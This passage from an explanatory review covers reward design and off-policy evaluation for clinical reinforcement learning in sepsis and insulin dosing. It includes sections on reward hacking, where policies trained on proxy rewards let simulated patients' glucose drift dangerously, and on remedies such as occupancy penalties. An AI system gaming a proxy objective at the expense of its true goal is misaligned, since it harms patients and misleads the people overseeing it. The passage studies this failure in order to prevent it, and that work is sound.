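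In the earlier example, with no discounting, fluids had a value of 69 and the vasopressor 78. Suppose the potential is 50 for a stable patient and 10 for one with low pressure or fluid overload. Reaching stability then earns 40 points immediately, so over the first four hours fluids earn an average of 28 and the vasopressor 24. When the stay ends, 50 points are subtracted if the patient is stable and 10 if not. The final values are 59 for fluids and 68 for the vasopressor, each 10 lower than before, so the vasopressor still ranks first.

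With a potential based on blood pressure, a system could connect a dose to its effect within one step while still aiming for survival. This would answer part of Jeter and colleagues' complaint. But the potential would not make the system treat low pressure when treatment doesn't improve survival, so researchers who regard adequate pressure as a goal in itself need a reward that changes the best policy.

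Many clinical rewards are of that kind, whether or not their designers intended it. A fixed penalty for every step with low blood pressure never cancels, nor does a penalty for each dose or for breaking a guideline.

A less obvious case is the reward in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which trains a language model to treat sepsis. At each step it adds

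−0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

along with a penalty of 0.025 if SOFA is above zero and hasn't changed. The function tanh limits the lactate term to 2 points in either direction, so that it can't overwhelm the reward for survival. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same formula with weights that clinicians set.

The SOFA term is close to potential-based, because a rise and an equal fall cancel when γ is 1. It still gives a bonus for a low final score unless the designer subtracts it at the end. In the lactate term, a rise and an equal fall don't always cancel. If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step, the total reward drops by 2 points. If lactate then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next four steps, the reward rises by about 1.5 points each time, or 6.1 in all. Lactate is back where it started, but the total reward is 4.1 points higher than if lactate had never changed.

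*medR* uses potentials differently. Its reward is the change in a health potential minus a penalty for each dose. It has no separate survival reward, so there is no original goal for the 1999 result to protect. Over a stay, the potentials cancel as before, leaving mainly the patient's condition at the end of the record minus the penalties for her treatment. An improvement that doesn't last therefore adds nothing to the total reward. The developers take survival into account when choosing among candidate rewards, partly by checking how closely each one tracks survival and stable SOFA scores.

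### What happens when only the reward changes

Researchers can compare these designs by training several policies in the same way on the same patients and varying only the reward. *medR* did this for sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. It judged the policies by weighted importance sampling, which estimates a policy's score (higher is better) from patients whose doctors treated them as the policy would have.

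| Treatment policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on physiology only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Trained on a language-model reward (GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

As a reward, survival alone did much worse than the others in sepsis. In dialysis, with only 857 patients, it did about as well as the best of them, and the intervals around the scores overlapped almost completely.

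The sepsis result is less decisive than it looks, because the scores don't measure survival. The team scored all the policies with another reward, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. If that reward also tracks physiology from hour to hour, it favours policies trained to improve physiology. The experiment's survival reward also covered only survival to discharge from intensive care, so it didn't test the 90-day reward that Komorowski and colleagues defended.

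The team's second measure was how often each policy matched the doctors' choices for patients who survived. In sepsis, the policy trained on survival matched 25.4% of the time and the GPT-4 version 27.7%. The difference is small, and by the team's own argument, some of those patients survived despite their doctors' poor choices.

In *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri tested something close to what Jeter and colleagues had asked for. Using 20,496 intensive-care stays, they compared a reward for 90-day survival with one that also penalised blood pressure below 65 mmHg. The 95% lower bound on the policy's estimated value was 88.64 with the penalty and 86.01 without it. The higher figure is mildly encouraging because a penalty can only lower a score, but the gap is small and both figures are estimates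 from old records.

For patients with low blood pressure, the policy with the penalty used less fluid and more often chose high doses of vasopressor. Vasopressors raise blood pressure almost at once, so a penalty for low pressure encourages their use even if survival doesn't improve.

*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined short-term and long-term goals for 50,021 operations, with a decision every 15 minutes. The reward was −15 if the patient developed acute kidney injury within three days and +15 if not, with a penalty of 1.75 whenever blood pressure was too low. Kidney injury is a more informative outcome than death here because it followed about 12% of operations, whereas 2% of patients died within 30 days.

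They evaluated the policy with a modified form of weighted importance sampling, and it scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They also found that kidney injury was least common when the doctors' doses matched the policy's recommendations, but this is weak evidence that following the policy protects kidneys, because the difficulty of the operation may confound the comparison.

Adiyeke and colleagues also tried a reward that added 3 points for normal blood pressure and subtracted 3 for abnormal pressure or sudden changes. Higher returns under this reward went with more kidney injury, the outcome it was meant to help prevent, and the policy's doses were less like the doctors'. The team went back to their first version.

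### Learning the reward from discharge summaries

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses doctors' discharge summaries to distinguish a good recovery from mere survival. A language model graded 25,370 intensive-care stays from 1 (an abrupt death) to 5 (a good recovery). On a sample of 150 summaries, it agreed with three clinicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

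Tan and colleagues then took pairs of patients with different grades and trained a neural network to assign a reward to each step, so that the stay with the better grade would have the higher total. Summaries that gave a clear description of the sepsis treatment counted for more. The network gives a reward every four hours, based on a judgment of the whole stay.

They trained four policies with conservative Q-learning, one using this reward and three using others. Of those three, the first rewarded survival alone, the second combined SOFA, lactate and survival, and the third combined survival with NEWS2, an early-warning score that adds up abnormal vital signs. A policy that chose doses at random served as a check.

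Scores under different rewards aren't comparable, so Tan and colleagues judged the policies by patient outcomes. For each patient, they measured the distance between the doctors' doses and each policy's recommendations. They then tested whether larger distances were associated with worse outcomes, after adjusting for age, initial severity and other illnesses. The table shows the change in each outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

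| Reward used in training | Odds of death | Organ-support-free days, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| Survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| NEWS2 and survival | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| None (random doses) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

The reward from summaries did about as well as survival alone on mortality. It did better on the recovery measures, and this advantage was smaller but still present among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations and don't claim that following the policy would help patients recover.

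Patients whose doctors departed further from the random policy's doses had more support-free days and came out of shock sooner, even though those doses contain no medical information. This is likely because random doses are moderate on average, so the patients whose treatment was furthest from them include many who needed little. Distance from a policy can therefore partly reflect how ill a patient was, which is a reason for extra caution.

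The recovery measures also depend partly on the treatment itself. A day on a vasopressor can't count as support-free, and Tan and colleagues count any patient on a vasopressor as still in shock. If a policy recommends low doses, its recommendations will tend to differ most from the doses given to the patients who received the most vasopressor, and those patients score badly on both measures by definition.

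### The weights are value judgements

Any reward that combines several measures must weight them against each other. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* gives +15 for survival and −15 for death, and deducts 10 points for breaking a sepsis guideline, a third of the difference between survival and death. It penalizes a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half of that score's range. Medical evidence can show how strongly lactate and SOFA predict death, but it can't determine how large the penalty for breaking a guideline should be relative to the penalty for death.

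The NEWS2 reward can rank a quick death above a slow recovery. Tan and colleagues subtract the score divided by 20 at each step, then give −1 for death or 0 for survival at the end. A patient who spends 17 steps at a score of 7 and then recovers totals about −6 before discounting, while one who dies at the first step totals −1. This may help explain why, of the four policies, the one trained on this reward had the weakest link with survival.

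Grades from discharge summaries also contain value judgements. The grading instructions rank a sudden death as worse than a prolonged one, though some patients would rank them the other way. Training also gives every one-grade difference the same weight, so moving from a prolonged death to survival with lasting organ failure counts as much as moving from a partial recovery to a good one.

A reward based only on survival avoids these exchange rates by giving every other outcome a weight of zero. That is also a judgement, and a patient who fears permanent dependence on a ventilator might disagree with it.

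*medR* cites Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, for the finding that small changes in the weights given to different outcomes can profoundly alter a policy. Researchers can test for this sensitivity by retraining with several plausible sets of weights and reporting which recommendations change. If a patient's recommended dose depends on the weights, her doctors need to know which outcomes the system was trading off.

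## What goes wrong when the recovery measure becomes the target?

A policy trained on a proxy reward learns to do whatever raises the proxy, which may not improve care. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in British monetary policy in 1975. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure".

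Suppose a hospital rewards a system for every patient who goes home alive by day 7, and compares two policies on similar groups of 100 patients.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Home alive by day 7 | 90 | 75 |
| Dead within 30 days | 15 | 8 |
| Alive at 30 days | 85 | 92 |

Policy A earns the higher reward, 90 against 75, although seven more of its patients die. Training would select it, and anyone who looked only at the reward would think it had worked.

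### Four ways a recovery measure can fail

The measure may leave out part of what patients value. Discharge by day 7, for example, doesn't capture a relapse on day 8 or how the patient copes at home. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of the field, gives length of stay as an example of a reward that can encourage premature discharge.

The measure can also improve without anyone getting better. Discharging a patient a day early, when she was going to recover anyway, improves the discharge figure but not her health. Rewards based on SOFA, such as the one in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning*, have a similar flaw because SOFA counts vasopressor doses. Under the older thresholds, cutting norepinephrine from just above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute to 0.1 lowers the SOFA score by a point, even if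 the patient is no better.

A measure that tracks health under ordinary care may stop doing so once a system optimises it. Doctors mostly send patients home early because those patients have recovered quickly, so in the records early discharge goes with survival. If a policy starts deciding who leaves, that link weakens. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, which isn't about medicine, has a simple model of this:

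reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × spurious feature

The reward is a weighted average of a treatment plan's true quality and a spurious feature, which raises the reward without being part of the goal. True quality has weight α, a number between 0 and 1, and the spurious feature has the remaining weight. If α is 0.6, a plan with a true quality of 80 and a spurious score of 40 gets a reward of 64. A plan with a true quality of 60 and a spurious score of 90 gets 72, so the program prefers the worse plan even though true quality has the larger weight. The more plans the program searches, the more likely it is to find one like the second.

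Finally, a system that chooses whom to treat can raise its recovery rate by favouring patients who recover easily. For example, a clinic might have ten places. Mildly ill patients recover 90% of the time with treatment and 80% without it, while severely ill patients recover 50% of the time with treatment and 20% without it. Filling the places with mildly ill patients gives a recovery rate of 90%, but only one more patient recovers than would have without treatment. Filling them with severely ill patients gives a rate of 50% and three extra recoveries.

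The AI Clinician can't do this because it recommends doses for whichever patient is in the bed, but a system that allocates beds, monitors or outreach calls can. Zhao adds that the effect may reinforce itself, because a group that gets fewer resources will seem to benefit less, which then appears to justify giving it even fewer.

### What happened when doctors and hospitals pursued a measure

Medicine has a long record of this problem. The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress those beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the trial was designed to test whether suppressing them would improve survival.

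The investigators enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. After checking that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, they randomised 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. So the drugs had already succeeded by the proxy measure in every randomised patient.

After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *final report cast study* (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and continued with a third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk. They stopped that part early too, after excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

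*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the CAST result too broadly, to heart conditions the trial didn't study. That is a fair objection to a blanket ban on the drug, but it doesn't weaken the finding that suppressing extra beats was a poor stand-in for survival in the trial's patients.

Blood sugar in intensive care followed a similar course. High blood sugar is associated with worse outcomes, and in 2001 a trial of 1,548 surgical patients in Leuven, Belgium, found that tight control with insulin cut deaths in intensive care from 8.0% to 4.6%. Many hospitals adopted tight control. The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, randomised 6,104 intensive-care patients to either a tight target of 4.5 to 6.0 mmol/L or a conventional one of 10.0 mmol/L or less.

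Tight control lowered glucose, but 27.5% of patients who received it died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% in the conventional group. Severe low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the conventional group. This difference may explain some of the extra deaths, though the trial couldn't establish that. A reward for keeping glucose in the tight range would have favoured the treatment with the higher death rate.

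The American Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program measures hospitals rather than individual treatments. Since October 2012, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The program first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, so the measure omits the worst outcome, although Medicare tracks deaths separately.

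Readmissions fell, but researchers disagree about whether the programme increased deaths. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) studied about 8 million hospital stays and found that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than the earlier trend for heart failure and pneumonia, though not for heart attack. For heart failure, the extra rise was about a quarter of a percentage point. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) found that these deaths were already increasing before the programme and saw no worsening of that trend when it began.

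The programme started nationwide, so there were no similar hospitals outside it to compare with. If hospitals also began to treat milder cases without admitting them, the remaining inpatients would have been sicker, and a larger share of them would have died even without the programme. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the penalties caused deaths. The fall in readmissions doesn't show that patients did better either, because part of it came from more thorough recording of diagnoses, which made patients look sicker on paper and so lowered the risk-adjusted rates.

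England's NHS Talking Therapies, which offers psychological treatment for anxiety and depression, has an explicit recovery rate. Patients fill in questionnaires at each session, usually the PHQ-9 for depression, scored from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7 for anxiety, scored from 0 to 21. A patient counts as a clinical case if she scores at least 10 on the first or at least 8 on the second, and as recovered if she finishes below both thresholds. Some anxiety disorders have their own questionnaire in place of the GAD-7. The calculation is

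recovery rate = patients who started as a case and finished below both thresholds ÷ patients who started as a case and finished treatment

Finishing treatment means attending at least two treatment sessions before discharge. The long-standing target was 50%.

A patient whose depression score drops from 10 to 9, with an anxiety score of 7 throughout, has recovered by this definition, while one whose depression score drops from 25 to 11 hasn't, though her life may have changed far more. People who leave after one session aren't counted. A service could therefore raise its recovery rate by taking on patients close to the threshold, or by losing its most difficult patients early. The formula creates these incentives, but that doesn't prove that services acted on them.

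The NHS has tightened the measure. *Reliable improvement* requires a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7, which is more than measurement error would explain, with no comparable worsening on the other questionnaire. *Reliable recovery* also requires final scores below the thresholds. For 2024–25 the targets were 67% for reliable improvement and 48% for reliable recovery. The change excludes the patient whose PHQ-9 score fell from 10 to 9 and counts the one whose score fell from 25 to 11 as improved. The new measures still don't separate the effect of therapy from recovery that would have happened anyway.

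People made the decisions in all four cases, so the cases aren't direct evidence about learned policies. CAST and NICE-SUGAR apply to learned policies most easily, because the doctors were trying to help patients without gaming the measurement. They targeted a measurement that predicted survival, but changing it did not have the effect that the prediction suggested. A system rewarded for the same measurement would face the same gap between prediction and effect.

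The readmissions programme and the NHS target apply less well to a learned policy. Hospital managers know the rules and have budgets to protect, while a policy has no motives and is limited to the actions available to it, so a system that doses vasopressors can't recode a diagnosis. But a doctor pressed to free a bed will usually refuse to send home an obviously ill patient, and a policy lacks that restraint unless its designers build it into the reward or the permitted actions.

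### Insulin, cost and health in a simulator

The direct evidence from reinforcement learning comes from simulators, where researchers can let a policy do harm. Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a policy scores well on the reward it was given but badly on the goal behind it. Two groups studied this failure with the same type 1 diabetes simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The policy uses the patient's recent glucose readings and insulin doses to set the next dose.

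*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) took a standard measure of the patient's health risk as the true goal and trained a policy on a proxy reward that prioritized the cost of insulin. The policy learned to save insulin and let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The program it started from, which imitated a conventional insulin controller, scored −72,600 on the health-risk measure. Training improved the policy's proxy reward, but its health-risk score fell to −599,000, about eight times worse.

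The cost-based reward was a plausible proxy because it was positively correlated with the health measure under the conventional controller. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some *base policy*, such as usual care, and hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. This definition excludes rewards unrelated to the goal and policies that are merely mediocre.

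Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had earlier used the simulator with the proxy and the true goal reversed. Their proxy was glycaemic risk, the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and their true goal was a low treatment cost for a patient with little money, counting insulin at $0.32 a unit and emergency visits at $1,350 each. Larger neural networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, and the total cost rose.

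Measured health risk improved in this experiment, so it isn't an example of a policy that harmed a patient's health. At these prices, one avoided emergency visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. A patient who could afford the insulin might be happy with the result. The two studies count opposite outcomes as failure because they assume different goals, and the simulator can't show which goal a patient has.

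Pan and colleagues also tried eight other proxy rewards, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and a video game. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. The decline was gradual in the diabetes case and abrupt, at a certain network size, in the other four. Most of the failing proxies remained positively correlated with the true reward, so a strong correlation in hospital records offers little protection against this failure.

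Laidlaw and colleagues say that they tuned their training settings to make sure reward hacking would occur, so that they could test ways of preventing it. Their result shows that a plausible-looking reward can produce a dangerous policy in a realistic simulator, but it doesn't measure how often clinical rewards would do so in practice.

Nobody appears to have documented a reinforcement learning system exploiting its reward while treating real patients. Zhao's survey warns about the possibility and reports no such case, though it wasn't a search for incidents. This absence is only mildly reassuring, because few of these systems have reached patients, and the hospital in the discharge example would have noticed nothing wrong if it had tracked only the reward.

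The closest well-documented case in real use involved a predictive model that didn't learn from reward but had the same flaw in its target. American health systems used it to select patients for extra care, and it ranked them by predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients for the same level of illness. They estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

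### Do the proposed remedies work?

Longer follow-up fixes the problem in the discharge example. If the reward is survival at 30 days, policy B wins by 92 to 85. But any cut-off still ignores what happens after it, and later outcomes are noisier and more delayed, which is why *medR* rejected 90-day survival as a reward. Longer follow-up also doesn't stop the clinic from scoring well by picking easy patients, whose recoveries may last for years.

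Measuring several outcomes helps if people can see them separately. Suppose the hospital gives 1 point for each patient home by day 7 and subtracts a penalty for each death. Policy A gets 15 more patients home by day 7 but has 7 more deaths, so it still scores higher unless the penalty is more than about 2.1 points. Few people would accept that exchange if they saw both numbers, but they couldn't see it from a single combined score.

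When the weights are in dispute, Zhao recommends reporting a *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one outcome without doing worse on another. Policies A and B are both on it. A third policy with 70 discharges and 10 deaths isn't, because B has more discharges and fewer deaths. The hospital can then rule out the inferior policies and choose among the rest, but the frontier doesn't account for outcomes that nobody measured.

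For dangerous treatments, designers can use a hard limit, which makes an action unavailable, or a large penalty, which discourages the action but still allows it. Zhao argues against relying on penalties alone, since training can favor incurring a penalty to gain a larger reward. In the sepsis system in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, for example, the penalty for breaking a guideline is only a third of the difference in reward between survival and death. Other things being equal, the policy should therefore break a guideline whenever it estimates that doing so raises the chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points.

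That might be sensible if the estimates were right, but extrapolation error often makes the largest estimated benefits the least reliable. The designers also cap the total reward at the equivalent of 20 points in either direction. Ignoring the smaller step-by-step rewards, a death already subtracts 15 points, so the guideline penalty can subtract only 5 more instead of the full 10.

A hard limit has neither weakness, as long as it applies to every decision. Some methods only keep the average number of violations low, and Zhao points out that this may not be enough when one violation can be severe. Limits also protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. A ban on discharging patients who need oxygen would stop some of policy A's early discharges, but it wouldn't protect patients who were at risk for other reasons. Laidlaw and colleagues write that constraints shift the difficulty from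 designing the reward to designing the constraints.

Penalizing departures from usual care doesn't require such foresight. This approach assumes that a proxy is most reliable in the situations where people came to trust it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared two measures of departure. The first compares the policy's doses with the usual doses for a patient in the same condition. The second compares how often patients end up in each condition and receive each dose there, under the policy and under usual care. Researchers call this frequency the *occupancy measure*.

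| Insulin policy | Health score in thousands (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the cost-based reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Same reward, penalty on unusual doses | −73.4 |
| Imitation of the conventional controller | −72.6 |
| Same reward, penalty on unusual conditions and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the health score itself | −43.4 |

Penalising unusual doses prevented the disaster but gave no improvement on the conventional controller. Giving slightly less insulin at each step can, over many steps, bring glucose to levels the controller would never have allowed. The occupancy penalty, which depends on the states the patient reaches, recovered most of the benefit of training directly on the health score.

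Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are measured relative to usual care, in standard deviations. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward under usual care is r, and D measures how far the occupancy has moved from usual care. Suppose r is 0.8 and the policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If the policy keeps to situations that make up half of usual care, in their usual proportions, D is 1 and the true gain is at least 0.5. If those situations make up only a fifth of usual care, D is 4 and the lower bound falls to −0.25, so it no longer rules out harm. If the policy takes patients into situations that never occur under usual care, the bound doesn't apply.

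The size of the penalty is hard to choose in practice. The table shows the best setting for each method, which the researchers found by looking at the true health score. A hospital that needs a proxy can't do this, because it can't calculate the true score. The weakest occupancy penalty the researchers tried gave a score of −164.0 and the strongest gave −113.3, both worse than the conventional controller.

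It is also unclear whether the methods that keep sepsis policies close to the records would help. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of treatments for which data are scarce, but here the data may be plentiful and the reward wrong. If doctors often discharged patients too early, the records would contain many early discharges, and the method would probably not penalize them. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the question to future work.

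Another approach is to correct the reward after seeing the policy it produces. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) again started with a cost-based reward in the diabetes simulator. A judge compares two courses of treatment, one from the learned policy and one from a reference policy, and picks the better one. The method then learns a correction to the reward, retrains the policy and repeats the comparison.

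The repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference, with fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a computer program made those comparisons using the true health score, with some random error, and clinicians would be slower and less consistent. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on the repaired diabetes reward for longer than they had during the repair, the patient's results eventually got worse again, because the correction had fixed the faults that earlier policies exposed and further training exposed others.

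### Patients who prefer comfort to longer survival

None of these remedies helps a patient whose goal differs from the reward. A man with advanced cancer who develops septic shock might have a 30% chance of being alive at 90 days with full treatment, after weeks in intensive care, and a 5% chance with comfort care. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, full treatment has an expected reward of −40 and comfort care −90. If he would rather spend his remaining days at home with his pain under control, the system ranks his options in the wrong order, and longer follow-up would not correct the ranking.

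Such preferences are common. Terri Fried and colleagues (2002) interviewed 226 older people with serious illnesses and a limited life expectancy. Nearly all wanted a low-burden treatment if it would restore their current health, but 74% would refuse it if they would survive with severe physical disability, and 89% if they would survive with severe cognitive impairment. *medR* warns that maximising survival alone may move patients away from wellbeing, although its evidence concerns physiology and agreement with doctors, not what patients wanted.

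Giving comfort some weight in the reward would be a poor solution, because a single average weight would be too low for this man and too high for a patient who wants every possible treatment. Komorowski and colleagues left patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment out of the AI Clinician's training data, but that gave the system no way to recognise such a patient at the bedside. This man's doctors have to ask him what he wants, or ask his family if he can't answer, before they consult the system. If he declines vasopressors, the system should not be allowed to recommend them, whatever survival benefit it predicts.

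## How is a policy scored on patients who were treated differently?

Developers score a learned policy by off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients whom doctors treated by their own judgement. They can give more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy, or they can build a model of how patients respond to treatment and use it to predict outcomes under the policy.

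### Reweighting the patients who match

*Importance sampling* reweights recorded patients so that, as a group, they resemble patients treated under the new policy. Each patient's weight w is a product of ratios, one for each decision:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ β(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a₁|s₁) is the probability that the learned policy would choose the treatment the patient actually received in her first state, and β(a₁|s₁) is the probability that doctors would choose it. If R is a patient's return and N is the number of patients, the policy's estimated value is

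(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … ) ÷ N

Most learned policies recommend one treatment in each state, so π is 1 if the doctors gave that treatment and 0 if they didn't. A single disagreement therefore reduces the patient's weight to zero. The score then depends only on patients whose treatments matched the policy throughout, and they count for more if doctors rarely chose those treatments.

Suppose there are five patients with two decisions each, and a return of +100 for survival or −100 for death.

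| Patient | Matched the policy? | Doctors' probability of these treatments | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | Survived |
| B | Yes | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 5 | Survived |
| C, D and E | No | Not needed | 0 | One survived, two died |

The estimate is (400 + 500) ÷ 5, or 180, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 900 ÷ 9, or 100. That score is possible, but it implies that nobody would die, and it is based on two patients. If B had died, the weighted estimate would have been −11.

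Unweighted importance sampling is correct on average over repeated samples, but any one estimate can be far off. On sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues found that its estimates fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude. The weighted version is biased in small samples, but its estimates vary less and approach the true value as the data grow. Komorowski and colleagues used it for the AI Clinician for this reason, while acknowledging the bias.

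### How many patients does the score rest on?

If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of 13 steps, independently, the chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy at every step is 0.5¹³, or 1 in 8,192. Only about 2 of the 19,275 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data would then count toward the policy's score. If doctors agreed 90% of the time, about 4,900 would.

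Researchers call the amount of usable data the *effective sample size*. The simplest version counts the patients whose weight isn't zero. A common formula also accounts for unequal weights:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Two patients with weights of 4 and 5 give an effective sample size of 81 ÷ 41, or about 2. Weights of 1 and 9 give about 1.2, because one patient dominates the estimate.

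Gottesman and colleagues tested their learned policy on 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps. The scores therefore came mostly from unusually short stays.

A policy that gives some probability to several treatments would keep more patients in the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this partly because doctors could then choose among the leading options. Another variant, *per-decision* importance sampling, weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps with blood sugar, where each step has its own reward. For survival, the only reward comes after every decision has been made, so the plain per-decision version offers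 no advantage.

### Using a model to fill the gaps

A model such as the AI Clinician's table of transition probabilities can simulate patients under any policy. Every record then contributes to the estimate, which varies little from sample to sample. But if developers also used the model to train the policy, the policy will favour treatments whose benefits the model overestimates, and the evaluation will repeat those errors.

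The *doubly robust* method uses real outcomes to correct the model. For a single decision, each patient contributes

Q̂(s, recommended treatment) + w × [R − Q̂(s, treatment given)]

where Q̂ is the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts a value of 60 for the recommended treatment, but its true value is 40, and doctors gave it to half the patients. The other half have a weight of zero and contribute 60 each. Patients who received it have a weight of 2 and an average return of 40, so they contribute an average of 60 + 2 × (40 − 60), or 20. The overall average is 40, which is correct.

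With enough data, the doubly robust method gives the right answer if either the model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices are right, which is how it got its name. For a sequence of decisions, it applies a correction at every step. But when few patients were treated as the policy recommends, there is little data for correcting the model, and Gottesman and colleagues found that some of the model's overestimate of the policy's value remained.

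*Fitted Q-evaluation* estimates Q-values for a fixed policy by repeated regression. At each round, the program finds the function f that minimises the average of

[r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)) − f(s, a)]²

over all the recorded steps. Q is the estimate from the previous round, and π(s′) is the treatment the policy would choose in the next state. The program fits f to the reward just received plus the discounted value of continuing under the policy. It then uses f as the new Q and repeats until the estimates settle. The policy's score is the average value of its first recommendation across patients' starting states.

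Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need any patient whose whole treatment matched the policy, which is an advantage for long stays. But if the policy recommends treatments that doctors seldom gave in state s′, the estimate Q(s′, π(s′)) is an extrapolation, and there is no small effective sample size to reveal this, as there would be with importance sampling. Fitted Q-evaluation, importance sampling and the doubly robust method all assume that the recorded state includes everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

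### Turning a score back into deaths

A score on the ±100 scale is easier to judge when converted to a death rate. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the doctors' policy scored about 30, and each survivor contributed about +51 after discounting over 13 steps. If everyone survived, the average would be 51, so an estimate near 50 implies almost no deaths. An estimate of 70 would require every patient to survive and finish in about seven steps instead of 13. Their model-based estimates included values of about 50 and 70.

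The same calculation casts doubt on the AI Clinician's score of 84.5. The system used a discount factor of 0.99, and patients in the Boston records had an average of 14.4 steps. A policy that saved everyone would then score about 87, so 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 1%. Even without discounting, it would mean a mortality below 8%, whereas 22.5% of the Boston patients died. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to have so large an effect. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, which describes a ventilation system called VentAI, reports a similar gap, with an estimated return of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for doctors.

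Gottesman and colleagues also checked whether these methods could be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones. They randomly split their data 50 times, each time training a policy on 80% of the patients and scoring it on the rest. They compared the trained policies with the doctors' policy, one that chose treatments at random, and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors.

The learned policy looked best under a weighted doubly robust estimator. Most of its estimates were above the doctors' average, while those for the random and no-treatment policies spread far below it, but the typical scores of all four policies were close. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared and the no-treatment policy appeared best. The no-treatment policy can only match patients who received neither treatment, and those patients were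 less ill to begin with.

### The dispute over the zero-drug policy

Jeter and colleagues had noticed the same anomaly in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of its 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. They asked how it could be better on average not to treat patients with sepsis, and concluded that something was wrong with the model or the scoring.

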